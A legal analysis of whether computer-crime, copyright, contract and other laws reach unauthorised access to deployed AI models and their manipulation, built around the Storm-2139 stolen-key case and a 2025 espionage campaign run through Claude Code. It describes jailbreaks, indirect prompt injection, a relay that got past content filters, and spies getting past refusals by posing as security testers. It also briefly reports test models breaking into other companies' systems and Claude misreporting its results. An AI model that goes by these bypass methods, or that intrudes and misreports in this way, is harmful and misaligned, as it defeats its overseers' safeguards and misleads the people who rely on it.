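# Unauthorised access to and manipulation of deployed AI models, and the gaps in the law

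## The kinds of access and manipulation, and the laws that might apply

A deployed AI model is one that people can already use, through a website, an app or a programming interface, or by downloading it. Unauthorised access means getting into a model without the right to use it, for instance with somebody else's password. Manipulation means getting a model to do what the company behind it tried to prevent, and many of the people who do this are paying customers who are entitled to use the model. Legislators wrote most of the laws that lawyers now invoke against either one to deal with break-ins to ordinary computers, the copying of films and software, and the shipping of sensitive technology abroad. How well those laws fit depends on where a model runs, who may use it and where its protections operate.

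### How people reach a model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which its developers produce by training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Companies that spend this much often keep the weights on servers they control and sell the model's answers.

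A model's provider is the company that develops it or offers it to others. The most familiar form of access is a chat account with a service such as ChatGPT. Software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel for requests from one program to another. The program identifies itself with a secret code called an API key, and the provider bills the key's owner, so anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money. Some providers also let API customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the model file.

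Often another company, the operator, builds its own service on a provider's model. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot might run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The chatbot's user may have no account with the provider and may not know which model it uses. The provider has a contract with the operator, and the operator may have one with the user, but the provider and the user may have no contract with each other.

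Anyone may download the model file of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run it on a personal or rented machine. The developer keeps no log of that use and has no account to suspend.

### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing certain outputs. Developers build some safeguards into the model's weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, rewarding the model for answers that human raters approve of, and training it on known attacks so that it learns to refuse them.

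The remaining layers surround the model while it runs. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar describe the usual order in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* A request first passes through a filter. Software then combines it with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user interacts with it. The model produces an answer, and a second filter checks it before it reaches the user. These filters are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. Account checks come before all these steps. A provider can ask for a payment card or proof of identity, turn away customers from certain countries, and suspend people who break its rules.

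Only the account check among these layers looks much like a locked door. A trained refusal is a tendency, and a system prompt is text that the model processes together with the user's input, so the right wording may be enough to get past either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers continually patching known attacks while attackers find new ones. One crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Success rates have been falling with new model releases, but the report still describes them as relatively high when attackers get ten attempts.

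Anyone who downloads a model decides whether to run a filter and what the system prompt contains, so the only safeguard left is the model's training, which further training on harmful examples can undo. In the research that the report cites, removing dangerous material before training held up about ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers' documentation generally does not describe a model's resistance to tampering or any tests of it, so outsiders can seldom tell how well a given model would resist. A provider can fix a flaw in a hosted model for all users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, which people may not adopt.

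### Six kinds of conduct

People misuse deployed models in roughly six ways. The legally important differences are whose computer the person enters and whose rule they break.

| Conduct | What the person does | Whose computer is entered | Whose rule is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using stolen credentials | Signs in with another customer's password or API key | The provider's, in the customer's name | The provider's rule about who may come in; the customer also loses control of the account |
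| Jailbreaking from one's own account | Words a request so that the model produces what its safeguards were meant to prevent | The provider's, by a route the provider opened to this user | The provider's terms of use; whether computer-crime law is broken too is in dispute |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a web page, email or document that someone else's AI system reads and then obeys | None by the attacker's own hand; the victim's AI system fetches the text and acts with the victim's permissions | The victim's control over the victim's own data and tools; the attacker may have no contract with anyone involved |
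| Extracting secrets or capabilities | Questions a model to draw out its system prompt or training data, or collects enough answers to train another model | The provider's or operator's, usually through an ordinary account | The provider's or operator's terms, and possibly its trade secrets |
| Altering weights | Retrains a downloaded model to weaken its safeguards | Only the person's own, or a rented one | The developer's licence, if it contains a relevant term |
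| Stealing weights | Copies the file of a closed model from the servers that hold it | The developer's, or its hosting company's | The developer's right to keep others out, and its trade secrets |

Using stolen credentials and stealing model weights are both similar to burglary, and computer-crime law was written to cover them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. The other four kinds of access and manipulation involve no obvious break-in.

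Indirect prompt injection is the most unusual kind. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, points out that the hidden text can reach a system the attacker never interacts with directly. For example, someone can hide instructions in a CV that a hiring tool will read. If the AI system can also send email or move money, the instructions can make it do so for the attacker.

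People use extraction to obtain either a particular secret, such as an operator's system prompt, or the model's skill. They copy the skill by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely use distillation on their own models, and some researchers have passed on substantial abilities with as few as 1,000 examples. The individual questions used for distillation need not look suspicious.

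Users can also alter a model's weights on the provider's machines. A customer with fine-tuning access to a closed model can try to weaken its refusals this way. The provider's terms then apply, and the provider can end the customer's access.

AI agents can also break into other companies' computers themselves. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses incidents in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic did this. Such cases raise a different question, which is how a court should judge intent when no person directed the intrusion.

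### The bodies of law

Computer-crime law protects a computer's owner against people who enter or damage it without permission. Lawyers call this permission authorisation, and it can cover all or part of a computer. In the United States the main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Under its broadest offence (as published on the government site govinfo), it is a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorisation, and thereby obtain information. Protected computers include any used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even outside the United States, so a provider's servers qualify easily. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

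The difficult element is authorisation. The statute never defines access "without authorization". It defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one is not entitled to obtain or alter, and for years courts disagreed about whether breaking a written rule was enough. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had taken money to search a police database. The Court held, as SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* records, that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The officer was allowed into the database, so his bad purpose did not make the search a federal hacking crime. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract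 can lower it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, regrets in its briefing *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) that the Court left open whether breaking terms of service can violate the Act.

Several other CFAA offences matter for models. One covers trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud. Another covers accessing a computer to further a fraud, unless the only thing gained is use of the computer worth no more than $5,000 in a year, so it might not cover a thief who runs up a small bill on somebody else's API key. A third covers intentionally causing damage by knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command. Damage means impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Leaking a system prompt probably causes none, since courts have generally treated disclosure of information as separate from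 damage, as Albert and colleagues note. Victims can also sue, usually by showing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

UK and EU law define criminal access to computers slightly differently. The UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The prosecution need not show that the person obtained anything. EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right where the offender infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble adds that a breach of terms of service should not by itself be a ground for criminal liability. In a jailbreak case, a British court would therefore first consider whether the provider had consented to the access. A court applying the directive's minimum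 requirements would have to decide whether a model's trained refusal counts as a security measure.

Contract law enforces an agreement only between the parties to it. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) explains that terms of use can bind people who never read them, provided they had reasonable notice, and that creating an account makes it harder to deny being bound. Damages for a small breach are usually small, so companies close the account more often than they sue.

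Trade-secret law protects confidential business information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the defendant must have acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. US federal law does not treat reverse engineering as improper in itself, which matters when the alleged theft consists of querying a public product.

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids bypassing digital locks, the technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Most courts do not accept fair use of the work as a defence, so bypassing a lock can be illegal even when the use of the work is fair.

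Product liability law makes the maker or seller of a defective product compensate anyone the product injures, so in a dispute about a jailbroken model the defendant is likely to be the provider. Older doctrine developed around physical goods and left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly says that it does.

Export control protects national security and foreign policy by restricting who abroad may receive sensitive goods, software and know-how. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, the restrictions depend on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it, not on whether anyone broke into a system.

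AI-specific statutes, including the EU AI Act of 2024 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, aim to protect the public from dangerous failures of AI systems. They mostly place duties on developers, such as assessing risks, securing models and reporting serious incidents, and do much less to address the people who access or manipulate a model without authorisation.

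### Four meanings of "legal gap"

Complaints that the law has a gap here can mean four different things, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes no rule covers the conduct. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows people to modify it freely. Someone who downloads it and, on a private machine, trains it to stop refusing requests enters nobody else's computer, breaches no term and takes no secret, so computer-crime law, contract and trade-secret law do not apply to the alteration. The law still applies to any crime later committed with the altered model.

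In other cases a rule may cover the conduct, but no court has said so. Jailbreaking from one's own account is the standard example. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that the CFAA already forbids it; Albert and colleagues find that reading plausible but far from certain. In August 2026 Cohen and colleagues reported that no court had yet ruled on how the Act applies to frontier models. People can easily mistake an unsettled rule for a missing one, as they do with indirect prompt injection. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that the statute does not cover this attack because whoever plants the instructions never passes through any gate. That is a fair point about the offences that require access, but the offence of transmitting a harmful command does not. It might cover hidden text that makes an AI system delete a company's files, if a court accepted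 that plain English can be a "command" or "information" under the statute.

A rule can also clearly cover the conduct and still be impossible to enforce. The CFAA extends to computers and people around the world, but, as Park and Albert observe, American laws are not directly enforceable abroad. A provider may know only that the requests came from an account with a false name and a stolen card. Once weights have leaked, even a victory in court comes too late to undo much, because nobody can remove the private copies, even if hosting sites take down theirs.

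The last kind of gap is a missing exception, where a rule also covers conduct it should allow. Researchers who test safeguards do many of the same things as attackers, and under the CFAA a person who intentionally accesses a system without authorisation is liable even if they meant to help its owner. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute people engaged solely in good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind courts or stop companies from suing. A safe harbour, meaning a promise or rule that protects such researchers from legal action or the loss of their accounts, would close this gap. Without one, a court that settled the jailbreak question by reading the CFAA broadly would increase the legal risk for researchers, because the same reading would apply to them.

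## Stolen keys and resold access: Microsoft v. Storm-2139

Computer-crime law covers the use of someone else's API key more clearly than most other ways of misusing a model. Microsoft relied on it in December 2024, when it sued a group it calls Storm-2139. The group had allegedly used Microsoft customers' stolen keys to make sexual images of celebrities, and had sold others the means to do the same. Microsoft also argued that the group broke copyright law by bypassing the filters meant to block those images, which is a much harder argument to win.

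### The keys, the tool and the relay

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers businesses OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants took keys from several companies, some of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to slides on the website of the US National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), 379 keys were compromised.

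Microsoft said in its public announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), that the network used credentials it had scraped from public sources. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they post online, and thieves use software to search for them. In its complaint, however, Microsoft admits that it does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys. It adds that at least one of the defendants had a history on a site that trades in data from breaches.

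The system had two parts. The first, a program called de3u, let users describe a picture and choose its settings in a simple form, without writing any code. The second, a relay server (a "reverse proxy"), forwarded each request to Microsoft with a stolen key, so that it looked like a paying customer's. The relay then collected the finished image, saved a copy on an Amazon server in Virginia and sent the image back. De3u also tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting the user's text, which the service does by default as a safety step, and reported when the filters had rejected a request. According to the complaint, these features helped the defendants work out how to get round the filters.

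Microsoft sorts the network into three tiers: creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the pictures. This matters legally because some of these people accessed Microsoft's computers, while others may only have supplied the means to do so.

### The seized website and the four names

Microsoft filed the suit under seal in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, against ten people it could not yet name. The group's infrastructure linked the case to Virginia. Besides using the Amazon server, the group had distributed de3u from a ".org" page, and the organisation that manages all .org addresses is based in Reston, Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft seize the website and redirect its traffic to Microsoft's investigators, as CyberScoop reported in *Microsoft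 moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*.

After the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, several people, including suspected members of the network, emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and some members posted the lawyers' personal details online. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason it dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, whom it connects with the relay software, though it can bring them again.

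In March 2025 Microsoft sent criminal referrals to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol, according to its annual survey of digital threats (Microsoft, 2025). There is little sign that the referrals had any result. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of its operations with entries up to June 2026, mentions arrests in Nigeria after one operation and prison sentences in Egypt after another. Its entry on Storm-2139 mentions the seizure but no judgment, arrest or charge.

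The civil case could end uncontested, as some of Microsoft's earlier suits did. In one of them, Magistrate Judge Ivan Davis noted in his *Report and Recommendation* that nobody appeared for the defendants at a hearing in March 2015. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York gave Microsoft a default judgment and made a preliminary injunction permanent. When a defendant defaults, the judge accepts the plaintiff's properly pleaded facts and hears no opposing argument. A default judgment would help Microsoft keep the group offline, but it would carry little weight on disputed points of law.

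### Entry with another customer's key

Microsoft's first claim rests on a CFAA offence with three main elements: intentional access to a protected computer, lack of authorisation, and resulting damage and loss. Authorisation is simple here because Azure admits only customers who identify themselves, and the defendants allegedly identified themselves as somebody else. In the language of *Van Buren*, the gate was down for them, and they allegedly used stolen keys to get in. The court therefore does not have to decide what the terms of use allowed or whether anybody's prompts were improper.

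Microsoft's CFAA claim depends little on what users prompted the models to produce. It covers three unnamed users, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, although Microsoft concedes that they do not seem to have made anything that broke its content rules.

British law would cover the unauthorised access just as easily, and a prosecutor would not have to prove a minimum loss. In Austria, where Microsoft says another defendant is based, using a stolen key would probably also meet the EU directive's requirement that the offender infringe a security measure.

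Damage is the weak element of Microsoft's claim. Microsoft asserts it without describing a deleted file or a broken server. It could argue that draining a customer's balance makes the service unavailable to that customer, but a defendant would reply that the customer lost money and no computer was damaged. Microsoft's complaint does not cite the CFAA's broadest offence, obtaining information through unauthorised access, which requires no damage. The generated pictures might well count as information under that offence.

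### Counting to $5,000

Whether a victim reaches the CFAA's $5,000 threshold for suing depends on what counts as loss. The statute defines loss as any reasonable cost to any victim, including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service. The hours an engineer spends tracing a leaked key clearly count, but the bill for the stolen usage may not. A broad reading of the definition would include the bill as a cost to a victim, while a narrow reading would exclude it because the service never stopped and nothing needed repair. The Supreme Court gave the narrow reading some support in *Van Buren*, where it described damage and loss as focused on technological harms such as corrupted files.

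Suppose a thief uses a company's key to make 50,000 images at 8 cents each, which adds $4,000 to the company's bill. The company's engineer spends 15 hours, at $100 an hour, finding the leak and replacing the key. The provider's investigators spend 40 hours on the case at the same rate.

| Whose costs | Narrow reading: response costs only | Broad reading: response costs plus the bill |
|---|---|---|
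| Customer alone | $1,500 | $5,500 |
| Customer and provider together | $5,500 | $9,500 |

The customer's own costs reach the threshold on the broad reading but fall well short on the narrow one. But the Act adds up losses to "1 or more persons", so the customer could also try to count the $4,000 the provider spent investigating, if the provider will disclose it. If the provider cancels the bill, the provider bears that part of the loss instead, and the amount may be smaller, because the provider has lost only the cost of the computing and any sales it had to turn away.

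Both companies count as victims under the statute, because anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue. The contract between them may matter more to who ends up paying. Microsoft's customer agreement, quoted in the complaint, makes the customer responsible for controlling its users' access to the service.

Microsoft itself should pass the threshold comfortably. It claims months of work by employees and outside lawyers, plus more than $5,000 worth of stolen services. Courts often refuse to count the cost of the lawsuit, but half an hour of staff time for each of the 379 keys, at $100 an hour, would come to $18,950.

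### Is a content filter a lock on a copyrighted work?

Under Section 1201, a plaintiff must show that a technical measure effectively controls access to a copyrighted work and that the defendant bypassed it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply some information, process or treatment with the owner's authority to gain access.

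Microsoft treats its own software as the copyrighted work in this case, rather than the pictures. That software consists of the programs that receive, route and filter requests on Azure. Microsoft identifies two locks on it, the API key and the content filter.

The key fits the definition well, since it is a secret that customers supply to get in. It is less clear whether using a stolen but genuine key counts as circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that entering a website with somebody else's password did not, because the intruder had used the password system in the normal way. A federal court in California rejected that reasoning in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), and neither decision binds the court in Virginia.

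Azure's filter is a set of classifiers that check both the user's request and the model's output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft argues that users who get a forbidden request past the classifiers reach portions of its software that would otherwise be closed. The wording of the statute gives this argument some support, because circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing a measure as well as breaking it. Microsoft's position is also stronger because only customers it has approved may fully control the filter settings, which resembles a lock that the owner opens for some people and not for others.

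Any customer can already run the same software by asking for a picture of a cat, which weakens the argument. The filter restricts only what customers do with the program. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to protect a printer maker's authentication routine because buyers could reach the program by another route. The court compared the routine to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. A content filter also doesn't require a password or other information that the owner hands out. When a cleverly worded request gets through, the filter has run as usual but wrongly allowed it.

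If the pictures are the work, a more basic objection is that they did not exist until somebody asked for them. Read literally, access means reaching something that already exists, so a request that creates a picture cannot unlock it. US copyright law also requires a human author, so a picture that a model generates from a text prompt alone generally has no copyright. Even if it did, Microsoft would need to show that it was the copyright owner whose permission was required.

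One good precedent supports the opposite reading. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court considered software that checked players of the online game World of Warcraft for automated cheating. It held that the software controlled access to a copyrighted work, the live experience of the game, which exists only while somebody plays. A work therefore need not be complete before someone gains access to it. But Blizzard's artists had made the characters and scenery in advance, whereas nobody at Microsoft or OpenAI had drawn the celebrity images.

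The claim about the key is arguable, the claim about the filter is weak, and a claim based on the pictures would be even weaker.

Section 1201 also forbids supplying tools designed primarily for circumvention, which could cover creators and providers who never entered Microsoft's system. Microsoft names Yuen in this claim but not in the CFAA claim, perhaps because the complaint connects Yuen's version of the relay with Google's cloud and apparently stolen Google keys. That connection also makes the section 1201 claim against Yuen harder, since a Google key does not give access to Microsoft's software. A defendant could also argue that a relay works equally well with keys that its users have paid for.

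Plaintiffs have a financial reason to try this argument. Section 1201 has no $5,000 threshold, and Microsoft asks, as an alternative to its actual losses, for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million in total. It asks for the same amount again for supplying the tools. If a court did accept that the filter is an access control, people who use prompts to get past it from their own paid accounts would face the same $200 minimum for each successful attempt. So would researchers, whose request for an exemption failed.

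### Trademark, racketeering and Virginia law

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, forbids using a mark in commerce in a way likely to confuse people about who made or approved something. Azure attaches a hidden label to each image, naming Microsoft as its source, and Microsoft alleges that the defendants spread offensive images carrying that label. The claim fits the statute poorly because the label was true, Microsoft's own system had added it, and the defendants' software could remove it. Microsoft's strongest argument is that viewers might take the label as a sign of approval. In its 2021 default judgment, the New York court accepted a trademark claim over malware that altered Windows and left Microsoft's marks in place, but those defendants had changed the product that carried the marks.

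Microsoft could recover triple damages under RICO, the racketeering statute, if it proves that members of an enterprise conducted its affairs through a pattern of listed crimes and that this injured Microsoft's business or property. Microsoft relies on two of these crimes, wire fraud and access device fraud. Access device fraud covers codes that people can use to obtain services from an account, so it fits a stolen API key better than any other offence in the case, and prosecutors can use it too. The pattern is harder to prove, because courts look for crimes that went on for a substantial time or threaten to continue, and most of the dated conduct falls within less than eight weeks, between 26 July and 17 September 2024. Microsoft therefore stresses that the group would have continued if Microsoft had not replaced the keys, and would probably resume with new ones. The RICO claim is plausible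 against the people who ran the service but weak against someone who only typed in prompts.

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with another person's movable property. The same Virginia court applied it to a bulk emailer in *America Online v. IMS* (1998). Microsoft can prove lack of permission as easily as under the CFAA, but it must also show harm to its computers or their value. A few thousand images put very little load on a worldwide cloud service.

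Interference with contract under Virginia law requires a valid contract that the defendant knew about and deliberately caused someone to break or end. Anyone using a stolen customer key can guess that the customer has a contract. Microsoft pleads that draining the accounts made it harder for both sides to perform their obligations, but it does not identify a promise that either side broke.

Microsoft does not sue the Storm-2139 defendants for breach of contract, presumably because they used other people's accounts. Internet Cases' *Computer Crime* describes a 2026 suit in which Microsoft did add breach of contract to a similar list of claims. The defendants in that case had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts of their own to obtain certificates that made malware look trustworthy.

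None of the claims against Storm-2139 belongs to the people in the pictures, who would have to use other laws to pursue whoever made or spread the images. The federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, became law in May 2025, after these events. It does not punish a person who makes an image and keeps it private.

### Resold access in 2026

Storm-2139's customers mostly wanted pictures, but buyers of resold access now also include people who break into computers. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Besides its price, resold access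 has the advantage for attackers that the provider's records name the customer whose key was stolen. If the provider suspends the account, that customer loses the service while the attacker buys another key.

Thieves can also steal several keys at once by attacking an AI gateway, which is software that passes a company's requests on to several models and often stores keys for several providers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed gateways, including theft of the credentials they hold. In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used AI agents to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secret codes of business applications, and then to act inside the organisations that owned them. Those codes did not belong to AI models, but programmers leave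 model keys in the same kinds of places.

The CFAA applies to these thieves and their buyers as it did to Storm-2139, though someone must first identify them. Prevention depends largely on customers. For serious work, Microsoft advises them to replace API keys with sign-ins tied to a particular identity, but none of the statutes in its suit requires this.

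## Is a jailbreak hacking? The 2025 espionage campaign through Claude Code

In 2025 a group of spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, to break into other organisations' computers. The break-ins were plainly crimes, but it is much harder to say whether the spies committed a separate crime by lying to Claude. When people jailbreak a model from their own accounts, the case depends entirely on what they asked the model to do, whereas a court can decide a case about a stolen API key without considering the thief's requests.

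### The campaign

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

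The group had written software that passed tasks to several copies of Claude at once. After a person picked a target, Claude mapped the target's network, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords. People approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying a database and sorting its contents, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

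Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of the requests, and could see only what passed through its own service. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got round the training by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences.

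Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared what it knew with the authorities. It has not said whose names the accounts were in or how the group obtained them. If the group used stolen accounts, the law is the same as for Storm-2139. This section considers the harder case, in which the group opened the accounts itself.

### What a second offence would add

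The operators are guilty of computer crime against every organisation whose systems they entered, whether a person or Claude typed the commands. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so the failed intrusions are crimes too. A further offence against Anthropic would make little practical difference to spies who are unlikely to appear in an American court.

Treating a jailbreak as hacking would matter more to other people. Somebody who persuades a model to write malware but never uses it has attacked nobody, so the jailbreak may be the only possible charge. The provider would also benefit. As the victim of a CFAA offence, it could sue under the Act if it had lost at least $5,000, and would not have to rely on its terms of use.

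Some companies already call jailbreaks hacking. In 2024 OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, and told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts", as Albert and colleagues recount. OpenAI was not making a claim under the CFAA, but the episode suggests who might face such claims if courts accepted that jailbreaking is hacking.

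### Access and authorisation

Under the CFAA's broadest offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operators intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorised access, and obtained information. Access is easy to show, because anyone who sends Claude a prompt makes Anthropic's servers run the model and return an answer.

Authorisation is harder to assess. A spy with a working account seems to have exceeded authorisation rather than lacked it, unless lying to get the account invalidates that authorisation.

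A federal court in Washington considered a similar lie in *Sandvig v. Sessions*. Researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by opening accounts with false details, which the sites' terms forbade. The court concluded in 2020 that this would not bypass an authentication gate, because the login details would be genuine, not stolen. On that reasoning, spies who register under false names still have real accounts. But *Sandvig* is one trial court's decision about websites that let almost anybody join. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so the group may have had to conceal its identity or location to get in. A provider that checks users' identity or location has a better argument that someone who lied about them never received permission.

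In the 2024 essay, Kilovaty called a jailbreak access without authorisation. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), a longer law review article, treats it as exceeding authorisation, because the attacker reaches parts of the AI that the developers did not authorise them to reach. The later version is a better fit for attackers who have accounts, but it brings in a narrower definition, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Van Buren*.

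### The gate in *Van Buren*

Nathan Van Buren, the police officer who took money to search a database, was sentenced to 18 months in prison before the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. His lawyers and the government disagreed about the word "so" in the Act's definition of exceeding authorised access, which covers information in the computer that a person is "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, read it as referring only to the method of obtaining the information, which is through a computer the person is allowed to use.

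The Court illustrated the difference with two folders. An employee who is allowed to open Folder Y does not break the Act by taking a document from it for a bad reason. If Folder X is closed to the employee, taking anything from it is an offence, even for a good reason. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It added that the government's reading would make it a crime to read the news on a work computer or use a pseudonym on Facebook.

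The Court said in a footnote that it "need not address" whether only technical limits can close a gate, or whether contracts can too. The next footnote points towards technical limits, because it connects authorisation with authentication, the process of checking a user's credentials.

Orin Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, found the footnote on contracts puzzling, since the Court had just refused to treat a workplace policy as a closed gate. Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a technical test, concluded that the justices had established that the CFAA is a law against trespass but left lower courts to work out which barriers count.

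If a contract can determine whether access is authorised, an AI provider could make it a crime to raise almost any topic with its model by forbidding that topic in its terms of use. The EFF doubts that a company could do this through clever drafting alone, because the Court refused to let liability depend on whether an employer words a rule as a limit on access or on use.

Personal warnings are a partial exception. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Act probably does not forbid collecting data from a public website against the owner's wishes. But, as the EFF notes with regret, the court kept an older rule that lets owners of less public sites invoke the Act against a user they have personally told to stop. Someone who returns after a ban is therefore in a weaker legal position than someone who has only broken the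 terms.

### Information and intent

The remaining elements look simple. Courts interpret "obtaining information" broadly, and reading it on a screen is probably enough. Kilovaty argues that it makes little difference whether the information was already stored in a database or the model generated it.

That is convincing for an outsider with a stolen key, because the Act then requires only information "from" a protected computer. It is less convincing for an account holder, because the definition of exceeding authorised access refers to information "in the computer", and an attack plan that Claude writes on request was not in Anthropic's computers beforehand. A prosecutor could answer that the text exists briefly in the server's memory before it reaches the user, or that the model's weights already contained the knowledge. Both answers strain the wording, and courts tend to resolve real doubt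 about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Intent would be easy to prove against GTG-1002 because it lied about its employer. More generally, Kilovaty points out that the wording of a prompt can show that the user meant to get past a restriction. Since good motives are no defence, the same evidence would also prove intent against a researcher testing the safeguard.

Kilovaty also worries about how courts would value a jailbroken answer. The heavier sentence can depend on what the information is worth, and instructions for making malware have no obvious price. GTG-1002 would face the heavier sentence whatever the answers were worth, because it was using them to commit further crimes.

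### The comparison with SQL injection

Kilovaty mainly argues that the code behind an AI system separates permitted content from forbidden content, so a user who deliberately gets past that code has passed a closed gate. Kilovaty compares this with SQL injection, an older way of attacking websites.

Many sites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. When a customer types a product name into a shop's search box, the site inserts the name into a command and sends it to the database. On a badly built site, an attacker can type text that the database treats as part of the command, and the database may then return other customers' records. Kerr regards this attack, called SQL injection, as unauthorised and illegal, even though the attacker used a public search box and stole no password. Kilovaty argues that if getting past a restriction with carefully chosen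 text is hacking in that case, it should also be hacking when the text is a prompt.

The comparison with SQL injection does show that an attacker can break into a computer through an input box that is open to everyone. But the shop's visitors have permission only to enter a product name, not to command the database, whereas Claude's subscribers pay for the right to give it instructions. Hidden instructions in a document are more like SQL injection, because the document's author had no right to instruct the reader's AI system.

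SQL injection and jailbreaks also differ in their results. SQL injection can expose existing records that the owner kept from the attacker. Some jailbreaks do something similar, such as those that extract a confidential system prompt or personal data that the model memorised in training. But a jailbreak that makes a model compose new text takes no stored data, so the comparison gives Kilovaty's argument less support for the conduct that worries people most.

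*Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2016) draws a distinction that could also undermine Kilovaty's argument. Getting past a real barrier is trespass, but some restrictions are only "speed bumps", which slow people down without denying them entry. Kerr classes the puzzles that websites use to screen out automated visitors as speed bumps. A password check is a real barrier because it establishes whether a particular person may enter.

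Most AI safeguards do not check who the user is. A trained refusal depends on the wording of the request, so under Kerr's preferred test it is a speed bump.

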